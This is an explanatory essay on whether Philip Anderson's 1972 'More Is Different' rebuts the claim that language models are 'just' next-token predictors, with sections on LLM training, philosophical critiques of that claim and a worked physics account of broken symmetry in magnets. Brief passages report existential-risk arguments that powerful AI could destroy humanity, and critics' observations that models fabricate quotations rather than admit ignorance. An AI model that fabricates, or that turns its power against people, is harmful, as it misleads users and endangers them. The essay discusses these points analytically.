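# Anderson's "More Is Different" as a reply to the claim that AI is "just" next-token prediction

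## What do people mean when they say AI is "just" next-token prediction?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A popular claim is that these models are "just" predicting the next token. People who say this usually mean that the models therefore cannot reason, or have no mind, or pose no serious danger. Some opponents reply with "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the parts does not enable anyone to work out the behaviour of the whole. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much of the popular claim is true and what people infer from it.

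### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. Other units then take in the output. Units are arranged in layers, and the multiplying and adding for a whole layer can be done by multiplying a list of numbers by a table of numbers, which is called matrix multiplication. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) put the number of weights in language models of that time at between ten billion and a trillion.

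The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little to improve some quantity, called the training objective. For a language model, the objective is accuracy in predicting the next token of existing text. In Millière and Buckner's example, the text so far is "The cat is on the". The network turns these tokens into numbers, runs the calculation and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.1 and the text does continue with "mat", the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, then moves it slightly. If "mat" now gets 0.12, the penalty drops to about 2.1. Training repeats this for trillions of tokens. To write text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to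 the end and runs the network again.

The model uses the same weights for every prediction, so adjusting them for the sentence about the cat slightly changes its response to everything else. It is therefore misleading to picture the model as a stored list of sentences it has seen. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result of training as an approximation of how language continues given its context, not a table of canned completions.

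Predicting existing text is also only the first stage of training. Companies then train the same weights on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that by reinforcement learning, which scores answers by people's preferences or by a rule that checks whether they are right. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, an old model without these later stages, who was president in 1880. It continued her question as if it were a line from a history book, made up some facts and never answered. The education writer Stephen Downes reports a chess comparison by Garrin McGoldrick that illustrates the difference later training makes. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another, which learned partly from its own games, chooses the move most likely to win. Both output a next move,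 but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

### An objective, a method and an operation

People use "just next-token prediction", "just statistics" and "just matrix multiplication" interchangeably, but the phrases describe different things. The first describes an objective, the second a method of fitting adjustable numbers to regularities in data, and the third an operation that the computer carries out. A network that looks for tumours in X-rays uses statistics and matrix multiplication but no tokens. An n-gram model, an older kind of program that estimates the next word from how often sequences of words occur, predicts text by counting and doesn't need a neural network. An argument that applies to one of the phrases may not apply to the others.

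The phrase "next-token prediction" is ambiguous, since it can mean the training objective or the form of the output. One of Piper's readers objected that every language model, at every stage of production, is a next-token predictor, because later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the form of the output, since a finished chatbot still produces probabilities for one token after another. But after reinforcement learning those probabilities no longer estimate how some existing text continues, so Piper is right about the objective. She goes too far, though, in crediting almost all of the models' intelligent behaviour to the later stages. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, note that the first stage still used the vast majority of the data and computing.

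AI products add other parts around the network, such as search, databases and tools, and these can matter a great deal. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model that also produced one token at a time but was connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Anyone who says that a model is *really* only predicting tokens could go further and say that it is only doing arithmetic. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why nobody is tempted to do so. They answer that engineers shaped the arithmetic for a task with tokens, and that this history gives it a function beyond arithmetic. By the same reasoning, later training in answering questions gives it a function beyond predicting tokens. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began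 as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to redesign it for children. In their view, WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers developed it to displace water and never reworked it.

The WD-40 example weakens the dismissal more than those who introduced it claim. WD-40 lubricates well even if it is "just a water displacer", so a "just" claim about what something is for doesn't settle what it can do.

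### From "just X" to "so it cannot"

The inference, a reductive dismissal, has a simple form:

- Premise: this system is just X, where X is some low-level description.
- Conclusion: so it cannot do, be or threaten Y.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that nothing fitting description X could ever do, be or threaten Y. People seldom state that premise, let alone defend it, and use the word "just" in its place. It is a fact about engineering that "this system predicts tokens", but a speaker who adds "just" is already assuming the conclusion.

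People use the claim to deny that AI has a particular ability, that it has a mind, or that it is dangerous. A critic in TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) holds that "just predicting the next word is not reasoning". Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025, in a passage that Piper quotes, that language models "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". Borella (2026), on a patent-law blog, begins his explanation of why AI will not take over the world by stating that a language model is a system trained to predict the next token.

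The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024, mocked such claims as "the religion of Justaism". On his list, GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator, "justa" gigantic autocomplete and "justa" stochastic parrot, and so the idea of AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy, or a ploy to distract people from nearer harms. He objects that the list mixes an empirical question, whether AI will match people at every task or take over civilisation, with a philosophical one, whether it will ever "truly think". A person could consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. Aaronson replied "it won't change civilization, it'll only seem-to-change it!" when a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge.

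The distinction between having a mind and having ability matters most for danger. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) analyses the case for existential risk as an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions thought or feeling. Proving that language models have no minds would therefore refute neither premise, unless someone also showed that only a thing with a mind could use great power against people. A description of the training objective doesn't show that. Evidence that the models lack ability does bear on the premise about power, for as long as that evidence holds up. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber oppose the dismissal, but they write that if AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat. This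 concedes too much, because the step from "just next-token prediction" to "no existential threat" needs an argument.

A system's inability doesn't make it safe either, because it can do harm by failing when people rely on it. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the dangers of large language models. Lin recounts that the phrase was shorthand for a broad critique of scale, training data sources and the harms of synthetic text, and that it became a general theory of what the models are only when others took it out of that context. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) treats the parrot metaphor as nearly perfect but rejects two of the conclusions usually drawn from it. It tells other sceptics to stop denying that the models are useful, and argues for keeping them out of schools because they are useful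 enough to spare students the effort of thinking.

### What the dismissal gets wrong

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the basic error of arguing that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is a collection of neurons firing. They say such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system of that kind inherently cannot have the capacity.

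Exposing the fallacy does not show that any model reasons. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up every reply in a gigantic prepared list. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, so what goes on inside a system matters. Millière and Buckner propose treating a language model as only a Blockhead by default and seeing whether evidence refutes that hypothesis. They think the evidence does refute it, because the models also blend patterns from their training data into new text.

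Hussain and colleagues adopt Aaronson's term "Justaism" and divide it into two kinds. The first, anti-simple-objectives ("it's just a next-token predictor"), assumes that a simple objective yields a simple system. They reply that by this reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers", since evolution's objective is reproduction. The second, anti-anthropomorphic ("it's just a machine"), treats attributing thought to a machine as a category error, on the grounds that cognition is by definition human. They grant that this argument is logically valid but object that it settles the question by fiat, and they note that scientists gained a good deal by dropping the same restriction for animals. They exempt critics who document particular failures and critics with a worked-out theory of what is missing, such as John Searle, or Bender and Alexander Koller on the gap between the form of language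 and its meaning. They consider it unsettled whether language models have cognition at all.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exacting treatment of arguments that use a model's causal history or workings to explain away its mind. For these arguments to work, the low-level explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means giving up the other. It must also be the better explanation.

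"It's just doing matrix multiplication" usually fails to rule out a psychological explanation. Most people think a human action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation, so critics need to explain why a machine is different. Appeals to the training objective often fail too. Predicting the word that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, so training on next-token prediction hardly excludes learning to reason. The low-level explanation is simple but tells us little, because whatever a model writes, one can say afterwards that it predicted the next token. Someone who supposes that a model can track other people's beliefs at least has to predict how it will do on the next test.

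They make one large exception, for a model's reports of its own feelings. Training data contain countless human reports of pain, joy and the taste of things, and practice in predicting such text plausibly explains fully why a model produces similar reports. This explanation does compete with the claim that the model is conscious, so the dismissal is much stronger against those reports than against the model's ability to do logic.

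In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the "just" claim confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution also produced ways of learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the main one is to predict the next sensory input and adjust the brain's connections when the prediction is wrong. This process produces a model of the world and ordinary thoughts about things like tigers and arithmetic. In his account, AI has the same layers: companies seeking profit, training on next-token prediction, and whatever structures that training builds. The "just" claim compares the AI's learning rule with a person's finished thoughts. At the level of learning rules, people are predictors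 too, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or about predicting the teacher's next word.

Alexander's best evidence is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents positions along the line as points on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curve. The training objective rewarded correct line breaks but did not specify any of this method.

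Predictive coding is still only a theory of the brain, though an influential one, and Alexander himself calls the parallel close but not exact. The comparison with evolution requires only that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, as it did with human beings. This refutes the general claim that simple objectives produce only simple systems, but it doesn't show what any particular model has learned. Hussain and colleagues add that the world in which humans evolved may have been a richer source of learning than text from the internet.

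### What the sceptics have right

The low-level description is true. Lin lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, but agrees that current language models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism. Low-level facts can also explain specific failures. GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41". According to Millière and Buckner, this way of splitting numbers largely explains why language models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers.

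Some critics use the description to predict how models behave. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, on his site aphyr (2026), calls a language model "a pile of linear algebra applied to an input vector". He reasons that because every possible input produces some output, models tend to complete tasks even when they should not, and make things up when they ought to say "I don't know". He reports meeting such fabrications nearly every day in early 2026, including a nonexistent quotation and article that a conference speaker attributed to him. This is a better argument than the bare dismissal. It also counts against the complaint in *Deflating Deflationism* that low-level explanations predict nothing, because the description led him to expect a behaviour that does occur. The critic in TechTalks likewise supports the remark about reasoning with a claim about evidence, that models have difficulty with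 tasks that need patterns they have not learned.

Read like this, "it's just next-token prediction" means something like "it fails in the ways one would expect from a system trained to predict text". Such arguments depend on evidence, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept them in principle but warn that they are hard to make successfully. A failure may come from how the input reaches the model. A model that receives "strawberry" as three tokens has no direct access to the letters, so when it miscounts the r's, the fault looks more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The TechTalks article dates from 2023. By 2026 Piper could tell Claude that a game it was modifying for her had crashed,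 and it would find the screenshot on her computer, read the error message and fix the fault while she did her job.

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, is often counted among those who dismiss AI as "just" next-token prediction. He wrote that a language model on its own has no real knowledge because, "at a fundamental level", it predicts sequences, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber took him as a leading exponent of the "just" view. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan replied that he had not intended a reductionist reading and wished he had phrased things more carefully. He had said that tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as" instead.

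Shanahan is concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein. We ordinarily use "belief" for creatures that can investigate the world and change what they say in light of what they find. A network that only returns probabilities does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so it is misleading to speak of its beliefs. A simple chatbot does behave, but it cannot walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. The word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, the ability to fetch web pages and run code, and finally a robot's body. All of these systems have a next-token predictor at their core, and Shanahan judges how far to speak of belief by the rest of the system.

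## What did Anderson argue in 1972?

Anderson (1972) wrote *More Is Different* in reply to other physicists. He worked on the theory of solids at Bell Laboratories, and he objected to the idea that only people who study the smallest particles do fundamental research. His four-page essay in *Science* is about how the sciences relate to one another and mentions computers only in passing. Forty years later, in *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson* (Matthews, 2012), he explained that "more" in the title usually refers to a change of scale, and "different" to behaviour of a conceptually new kind.

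### The dispute over fundamental research

Particle physicists look for the basic constituents of matter and the laws they obey. Solid-state physicists study what large numbers of atoms do together in metals, magnets and crystals. In *Fundamental Disputations*, the historian Joseph Martin describes how the two groups competed for money and prestige in the United States during the Cold War. In 1970 the government spent almost four times as much on particle physics as on basic solid-state research, although the solid-state division of the American Physical Society had more than twice as many members as the particle division. From 1957 to 1967 the National Academy of Sciences admitted six solid-state physicists and 27 nuclear and particle physicists.

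Much of the dispute was about the word "fundamental", which often meant the same as "important". In 1964 Weisskopf and Weinberg, in *Two Open Letters*, disagreed about how much particle physics matters to everyone else. Victor Weisskopf, who then directed the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, wrote that the nucleon (a proton or neutron) "is the basis of all matter and therefore of all science". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, replied that few other parts of science were waiting for results from particle physics, which was in that sense "rather remote" from them. (Steven Weinberg, the particle physicist who later argued against Anderson, is a different person.)

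Three years later, in *Nuclear Structure And Modern Research*, Weisskopf named the two attitudes. "Intensivists" care only about first principles and regard the rest of science as application, while "extensivists" value research for its usefulness to other sciences and other human activities. He called both positions extreme and declined to take sides.

Anderson quotes a slightly earlier passage by Weisskopf, which says that intensive research looks for fundamental laws and extensive research explains phenomena using known laws. Weisskopf counts solid-state physics as extensive. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote this passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and urge the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems.

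The passage describes both kinds of work as "basic research", so Anderson's complaint fits the materials scientist better than it fits Weisskopf. But Weisskopf does assume that once physicists know the laws, all that remains is to apply them, and Anderson attacks this assumption. He first did so in a 1967 lecture at the University of California, San Diego, which he later expanded into the essay. Martin quotes Anderson as recalling that it came from "a buildup of resentment and discontent". This helps explain why the essay's conclusion is about the status of different kinds of research as well as how nature works.

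### The argument step by step

Anderson separates two claims. The reductionist hypothesis is that the laws of a system's parts govern everything the system does. The constructionist hypothesis is that someone who knows those laws can start from them and work out what large systems do. He accepts the reductionist hypothesis and rejects the constructionist one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

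1. The same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies.
2. It does not follow that someone who knows these laws can work out from them how large systems behave.
3. In fact the attempt breaks down because of "scale and complexity". Simple extrapolation from a few particles does not explain what large and complex collections of particles do.
4. Instead, new properties appear at each level of complexity. To understand them, scientists need new laws, concepts and generalisations, and finding these takes as much inspiration and creativity as the work at the level below.
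5. Conclusion: research at the higher levels is as fundamental as research into the laws of particles.

The claim that construction does not follow from reduction is a point of logic, so one counterexample is enough to prove it. The card game patience is one. Its rules govern every move, and anyone can check that each move in a finished game was legal. Every possible deal either can be won with legal moves or can't, so the rules also fix the share of deals that are winnable. But a player can know the rules perfectly and have no idea what that share is. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order a pack of cards, far too many to check, so the practical way to find out is to play many deals and count the wins. Regular players also use concepts that aren't in the rules, such as blocked columns and buried cards.

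Noughts and crosses is as rule-governed as patience, but a child with enough time can work out from its rules that neither side can force a win. Both games reduce completely to their rules, but construction works only for noughts and crosses. We therefore can't infer from the reductionist hypothesis whether construction will work for a given system. Anderson's further claim that construction breaks down for large collections of particles needs evidence from physics.

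An imaginary player with unlimited time could work out the share of winnable deals from the rules. Anderson is cautious about whether an imaginary physicist could do the same for matter. He calls synthesis, the step from parts to whole, "all but impossible", and describes the relation between a system and its parts as "intellectually a one-way street". Martin takes him to mean that scientists cannot do it in practice, and points out that this was enough for Anderson to defend his field. In 2001 Anderson conceded that a "perverse reader" could imagine a "super-Einstein" who would foresee at least the outlines of what happens at a new scale. He thought it more relevant that the real Einstein had tried and failed to explain superconductivity.

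Other readers find a bolder claim in the essay. In *Is More Different?*, the philosopher Paul Mainwood (2006) attributes two theses to Anderson and his followers. One is that the smallest entities and their laws determine everything else. The other is that some properties of large systems are so different that they and the laws that govern them are in no way inferior in status to those of particles. Mainwood reads this as a claim about the world and not only about research methods, though he admits that Anderson shifts between the two. The ambiguity arises partly because Anderson uses "fundamental" both for the laws of particles and for research that isn't about them.

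The practical reading is enough to support Anderson's conclusion about research, because researchers are not super-Einsteins. The bolder reading also needs an account of what makes a property new, and Anderson gives examples but no definition. Mainwood notes that a property can't count as new just because none of the parts has it, since even an object's total mass would then count.

### The hierarchy of sciences

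Anderson arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy, in which the basic things that science X studies obey the laws of science Y. From the top level down, it runs:

| Science X | Science Y |
|---|---|
| social sciences | psychology |
| psychology | physiology |
| … | … |
| cell biology | molecular biology |
| molecular biology | chemistry |
| chemistry | many-body physics |
| solid-state or many-body physics | elementary particle physics |

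Many-body physics is the study of large numbers of interacting particles. Each row of the table is a small reductionist hypothesis. Anderson accepts them all, but he denies that they make any science X "just applied Y". He writes, "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." A reply to the claim that AI is "just next-token prediction" can likewise accept that AI predicts the next token and object only to the word "just".

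The new laws that Anderson expects at each level are regularities that appear only when many parts act together, and that scientists discover by studying the large system. They are not new forces, since nearly everything he discusses obeys ordinary electrodynamics and quantum theory at every level. He warns readers not to confuse his point with the familiar fact that physicists need general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for the atom.

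Anderson also does not want each science to ignore the one below it. Taking a system apart can be very fruitful, even when nobody could have predicted the system from its parts. He says that biology "has certainly taken on a whole new aspect" since biologists reduced genetics to biochemistry and biophysics. He rejects the advice of Brian Pippard, a Cambridge physicist, that scientists should each "cultivate our own valley" and not try to build roads over the mountains between the sciences. Anderson thinks such roads are often the quickest route to another part of one's own science.

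Near the end of the essay, Anderson complains about molecular biologists who seem determined to reduce everything about the human organism to "only" chemistry, "from the common cold and all mental disease to the religious instinct". He argues that there are surely more levels of organisation between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, and that each level may need a new set of concepts. His biographer Andrew Zangwill writes in *Philip Anderson* (2022) that the essay appealed to physiologists and ecologists who felt that molecular biologists were marginalising them.

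In this passage Anderson comes closest to the modern argument about AI. The molecular biologists thought that chemistry would be enough to explain religious instinct and mental illness, but they did not deny that these exist. People who dismiss a language model as "just" next-token prediction usually deny that it has some ability at all.

### Broken symmetry as an illustration

Anderson's main evidence against construction is broken symmetry, a phenomenon from his own field. A symmetry is a change, such as a reflection or a swap of parts, that leaves the laws or the system the same. Symmetry is broken when a large body settles into a state that lacks a symmetry of the laws governing it. Crystals and magnets are familiar examples, and Anderson works up to them from ammonia, a small molecule.

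Anderson took his evidence from many-body physics because he thought it was closer to the fundamental laws than any other science that deals with real complexity. If scientists can't work up from those laws even there, they are unlikely to manage it in psychology. Physicists had also begun to develop a general theory of how differences in quantity become differences in kind, at least for matter.

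Anderson's general claim is separate from broken symmetry, however, which is his illustration of it. He says only that the theory of broken symmetry "may be of help in making more generally clear" how construction breaks down. A system can resist construction without breaking any symmetry, as patience does. If physicists could derive every broken symmetry from the laws of particles, the general claim might still be true, though it would lose its best-developed example. Finding a broken symmetry in a new system doesn't by itself show that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour from its parts.

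Anderson begins to speculate openly when he moves from crystals to living things. He suggests that the next stage after the crystal is a regular structure that carries information, such as DNA or a line of type. He also considers regular pulsing in time, which he finds in organisms, speech and computing machines. To "pile speculation on speculation", he adds that hierarchy or specialisation of function might come next. At some point, he says, one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and "start calling it increasing complication". He therefore stops describing the stages in terms of symmetry well before he reaches psychology or the social sciences.

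He then warns, in a passage that people who borrow the argument seldom repeat, that there "may well be no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in the simplest physical and chemical systems and how it arises in "the truly complex cultural and biological ones". He makes one exception, for the one-way relation between a system and its parts. Someone who applies the essay to a brain, an economy or a computer program can therefore cite Anderson for the general idea that it is much easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its parts, but they need separate evidence that the system changes in the way a crystal or a magnet does.

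### Anderson's view in 1991

In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) described the essay as one of the "early manifestos" of a quiet revolution in physics, from reducing complexity to simplicity towards explaining how complexity develops out of simplicity. He wrote that a large collection of simple objects could exhibit an "emergent property", although the word "emergence" does not appear in the 1972 essay. He traced the term to 19th-century debates about evolution, where it referred to properties that do not already exist in the underlying material, and gave life and consciousness as examples. The 1972 argument supports a more modest sense of emergence, in which a large system's behaviour calls for a higher-level description. Such a description predicts behaviour from a few large-scale variables, without tracking every part.

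Physicists were still arguing over the word "fundamental". Anderson quoted a New York Times article by Marvin Goldberger and Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote that physicists outside particle physics were applying the fundamental laws, which had been known since the 1920s, rather than searching for them. He asked what broken symmetry and fractals were, if not fundamental. By this time he also had other examples of complex behaviour with simple origins, so broken symmetry had become one mechanism among several. A disordered material can have completely different properties from a regular one with a few impurities, and simple deterministic equations can produce chaos.

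Anderson listed neural networks and learning systems among the "strange fields" whose researchers were applying for jobs in physics departments. He also wrote that work on complexity was leading towards artificial intelligence, among other sciences. He welcomed the attempt to make a single subject of all the ways new properties emerge, but feared that it might end up like General Systems Theory, which he considered a well-meant, premature and "intellectually lightweight" attempt at an overall structure. He wanted specific mechanisms that people could test. He wrote that one of these would occasionally turn out to apply in more than one science, but that researchers who value their integrity "do not attempt to force the integration".

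## How does a large body come to have less symmetry than its laws?

Anderson describes symmetry as "the existence of different viewpoints from which the system appears the same". Laws and objects can both have symmetries, and the two need not match. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) gives the example of a pencil balanced on its point. Gravity pulls straight down, so the laws that govern the pencil are the same for every compass direction, and the upright pencil looks the same from every side. But a sharp pencil always falls, and then it points in one direction, so it has lost a symmetry that the laws still have.

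This is broken symmetry, and physicists call it spontaneous when it takes no noticeable lopsided force. The laws remain symmetrical, since the pencil could equally well have fallen in any other direction.

The pencil is a single object, but Anderson wanted to show what happens as the number of parts grows. His examples run from a molecule of four atoms to a crystal.

### From ammonia to a crystal

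Chemists draw the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge that points in a definite direction. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student, because his professor had just taught him that nothing has an electric dipole moment.

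The professor's rule applied only to stationary states, which do not change over time, and the pyramid is not one of them. The nitrogen lacks the energy to push through the triangle of hydrogens, but it can pass through by a quantum process called tunnelling, which turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. The only stationary states are superpositions that combine the pyramid and its inverse in equal shares. The dipole moments of the two pyramids cancel, so a stationary state of ammonia has the same mirror symmetry as the laws.

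Anderson then turns to heavier molecules of the same shape and writes that phosphine, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen, inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. This figure is wrong by a factor of about a billion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that nobody had detected the inversion in more than 80 years of trying, and their calculations imply a rate of at most about three times a second. The energy barrier in phosphine is more than five times as high as in ammonia, and tunnelling falls off roughly exponentially as a barrier gets higher or wider.

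The next example is phosphorus trifluoride, which has fluorine in place of the hydrogen and does not invert at a measurable rate. Anderson was still sure that in theory it would invert in a reasonable time. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, are left-handed or right-handed spirals, and they never change from one to the other, either by tunnelling or through heat at normal temperatures. At this point, he says, the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken".

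The symmetry survives in a population of sugar molecules. Sugar made chemically near equilibrium contains, on average, equal numbers of both mirror-image forms. Living things make only one form, and Anderson remarks that it took living matter to produce an actual imbalance.

Anderson's last example is a ferroelectric crystal. Each repeating unit of the crystal has a dipole moment, and these line up, so the whole crystal has one too. An electric field can reverse the crystal's dipole moment. The reversed crystal has exactly the same energy, but without a field the reversal would take longer than the age of the universe.

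In small molecules, the rate of inversion depends much more on the height of the barrier and the weight of the atoms than on the number of atoms. Ammonia and phosphine each have four atoms, yet with the corrected figure for phosphine, their rates differ by a factor of about ten billion. *Optical Activity, Hund Paradox, and Molecular Parity Violation* (2011) calculates an even more extreme case: disulfur dichloride, which also has four atoms, would stay left-handed or right-handed for far more than 10⁵⁰ years.

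A molecule's surroundings also matter. In 1927 the physicist Friedrich Hund asked why chemists find molecules that are either left-handed or right-handed, when quantum theory says that the lowest-energy state is a superposition of both. A widely accepted answer is decoherence, in which contact with the environment destroys the superposition. Trost and Hornberger (2008), in *Hund's paradox and the collisional stabilization of chiral molecules*, worked out how collisions with a surrounding gas can hold a molecule in one form. According to McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, even ammonia tunnels freely only in a cold, thin gas, and in most situations it has a definite shape. Anderson's essay leaves out the environment, which is why Mainwood calls his choice of molecules "slightly unfortunate".

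The crystal is a better example because the number of atoms itself keeps its state from changing. A simple model of a magnet shows how.

### A magnet worked through

In a simple model of a magnet, each of N atoms acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that points either up or down. Two spins have less energy when they point the same way. In the mean-field version, every spin interacts equally with every other, which is unrealistic but makes the model easy to solve. Flipping every spin leaves the energy the same, because it doesn't change which spins point the same way. The laws are therefore symmetric between up and down.

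The magnetisation, m, is the average of all the spins, counting up as +1 and down as −1. It is an order parameter, a measurable quantity that is zero in the symmetrical state and non-zero once the symmetry is broken. Three steps give its value at a temperature T:

1. Each spin is in the combined field of all the others, which is proportional to m. The energy of the spin is −kT<sub>c</sub>m if it points up and +kT<sub>c</sub>m if it points down. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies, and T<sub>c</sub> is a temperature that depends on how strongly the spins interact.
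2. Heat jostles the spins. The odds of up against down are e^(mT<sub>c</sub>/T) to e^(−mT<sub>c</sub>/T), so the average spin is tanh(mT<sub>c</sub>/T). The function tanh x is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large.
3. The average spin is also m, by definition. So m = tanh(mT<sub>c</sub>/T).

One solution is always m = 0, since equal numbers of up and down spins produce no field. Whether the magnet stays there depends on the temperature. If a chance fluctuation raises m to 0.5 at 2T<sub>c</sub>, the resulting field can sustain an average of only tanh(0.25), or about 0.24. That in turn sustains about 0.12, and the magnetisation dies away. At 0.5T<sub>c</sub>, a chance magnetisation of 0.01 produces a field that sustains 0.02, which sustains 0.04, and so on until m levels off at about 0.96.

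At T<sub>c</sub> and above, the equation's only solution is zero magnetisation. At 0.9T<sub>c</sub> the magnetisation is about 0.53, with roughly 76 spins in 100 pointing the same way, and at 0.5T<sub>c</sub> it is about 0.96, with 98 in 100. Reversing the sign of a solution gives another solution, so −0.53 and −0.96 are solutions too. Each pair of solutions together has the symmetry of the laws, but the magnet can only be in one of the two states at a time.

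The change at T<sub>c</sub> is a phase transition, a change in a system's overall state at a critical value of some quantity, in this case temperature. The magnetisation grows smoothly from zero as the magnet cools, but the number of stable states jumps from one to two. The jump is sharp only if there are infinitely many spins, an idealisation called the thermodynamic limit, and people disagree about what this implies for Anderson's argument. In a finite magnet the transition spreads over a range of temperatures. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, note that this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of spins. The range is about one per cent of T<sub>c</sub> for 10,000 spins and about one part in a hundred billion for 10²² spins, which is more typical of a handheld magnet.

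The magnet settles where its free energy is lowest. Free energy is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, which measures how many arrangements of the spins are possible. Aligned spins have less energy but far fewer arrangements. Ten spins, for example, can be half up and half down in 252 ways, but all up in only one. At 0.5T<sub>c</sub>, going from m = 0 to m = 0.96 lowers the energy by about 0.92kT per spin, and the lost entropy adds back about 0.59kT, so the free energy falls by about 0.33kT per spin. Above T<sub>c</sub>, the effect of the lost entropy always outweighs the drop in energy, so the spins stay mixed.

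### Why size matters

To flip from mostly up to mostly down, the magnet has to pass through m = 0, where its free energy is higher. At 0.5T<sub>c</sub> this barrier is 0.33kT for each spin, so it is 3.3kT for 10 spins and 330kT for 1,000. The spins can only get over it if heat happens to push enough of them the wrong way at once. Ma and colleagues show that the average wait for a flip grows as e^(CN), where C is the height of the barrier per spin, measured in units of kT. Their formula gives these rough factors:

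| Number of spins | At 0.9T<sub>c</sub> (C ≈ 0.008) | At 0.5T<sub>c</sub> (C ≈ 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 26 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 10¹⁴² |
| 10,000 | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁴¹⁸ |

Suppose a magnet with no barrier would flip in about a trillionth of a second. At 0.5T<sub>c</sub>, a magnet of 10 spins would still flip billions of times a second. One with 100 spins would flip every two or three minutes, and one with about 210 would usually take longer than the age of the universe to flip.

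The laws allow the flip at every size, and the spins are the same in both magnets. Over a day, the magnetisation of the 10-spin magnet averages out to zero, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest, but the 1,000-spin magnet points one way for as long as anyone could watch it. The difference in number becomes a difference in kind, for all practical purposes, because the typical time between flips has N in its exponent.

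Lasting magnetisation depends on temperature and the pattern of connections as well as size. At 0.9T<sub>c</sub>, even 1,000 spins lengthen the wait only a few thousand times, and above T<sub>c</sub> no number of spins will produce a lasting magnetisation. McKenzie points out that the mean-field method fails completely for a line of spins that interact only with their nearest neighbours. The method predicts a phase transition, but a real line has no magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero, however long it is. When a stretch of the line flips, only the spins at its two ends point the opposite way from a neighbour, so a long stretch takes no more energy to flip than a short one. In a three-dimensional block, the boundary of a flipped region grows with the region, so the barrier grows with the size of the block, though more slowly than in the mean-field model.

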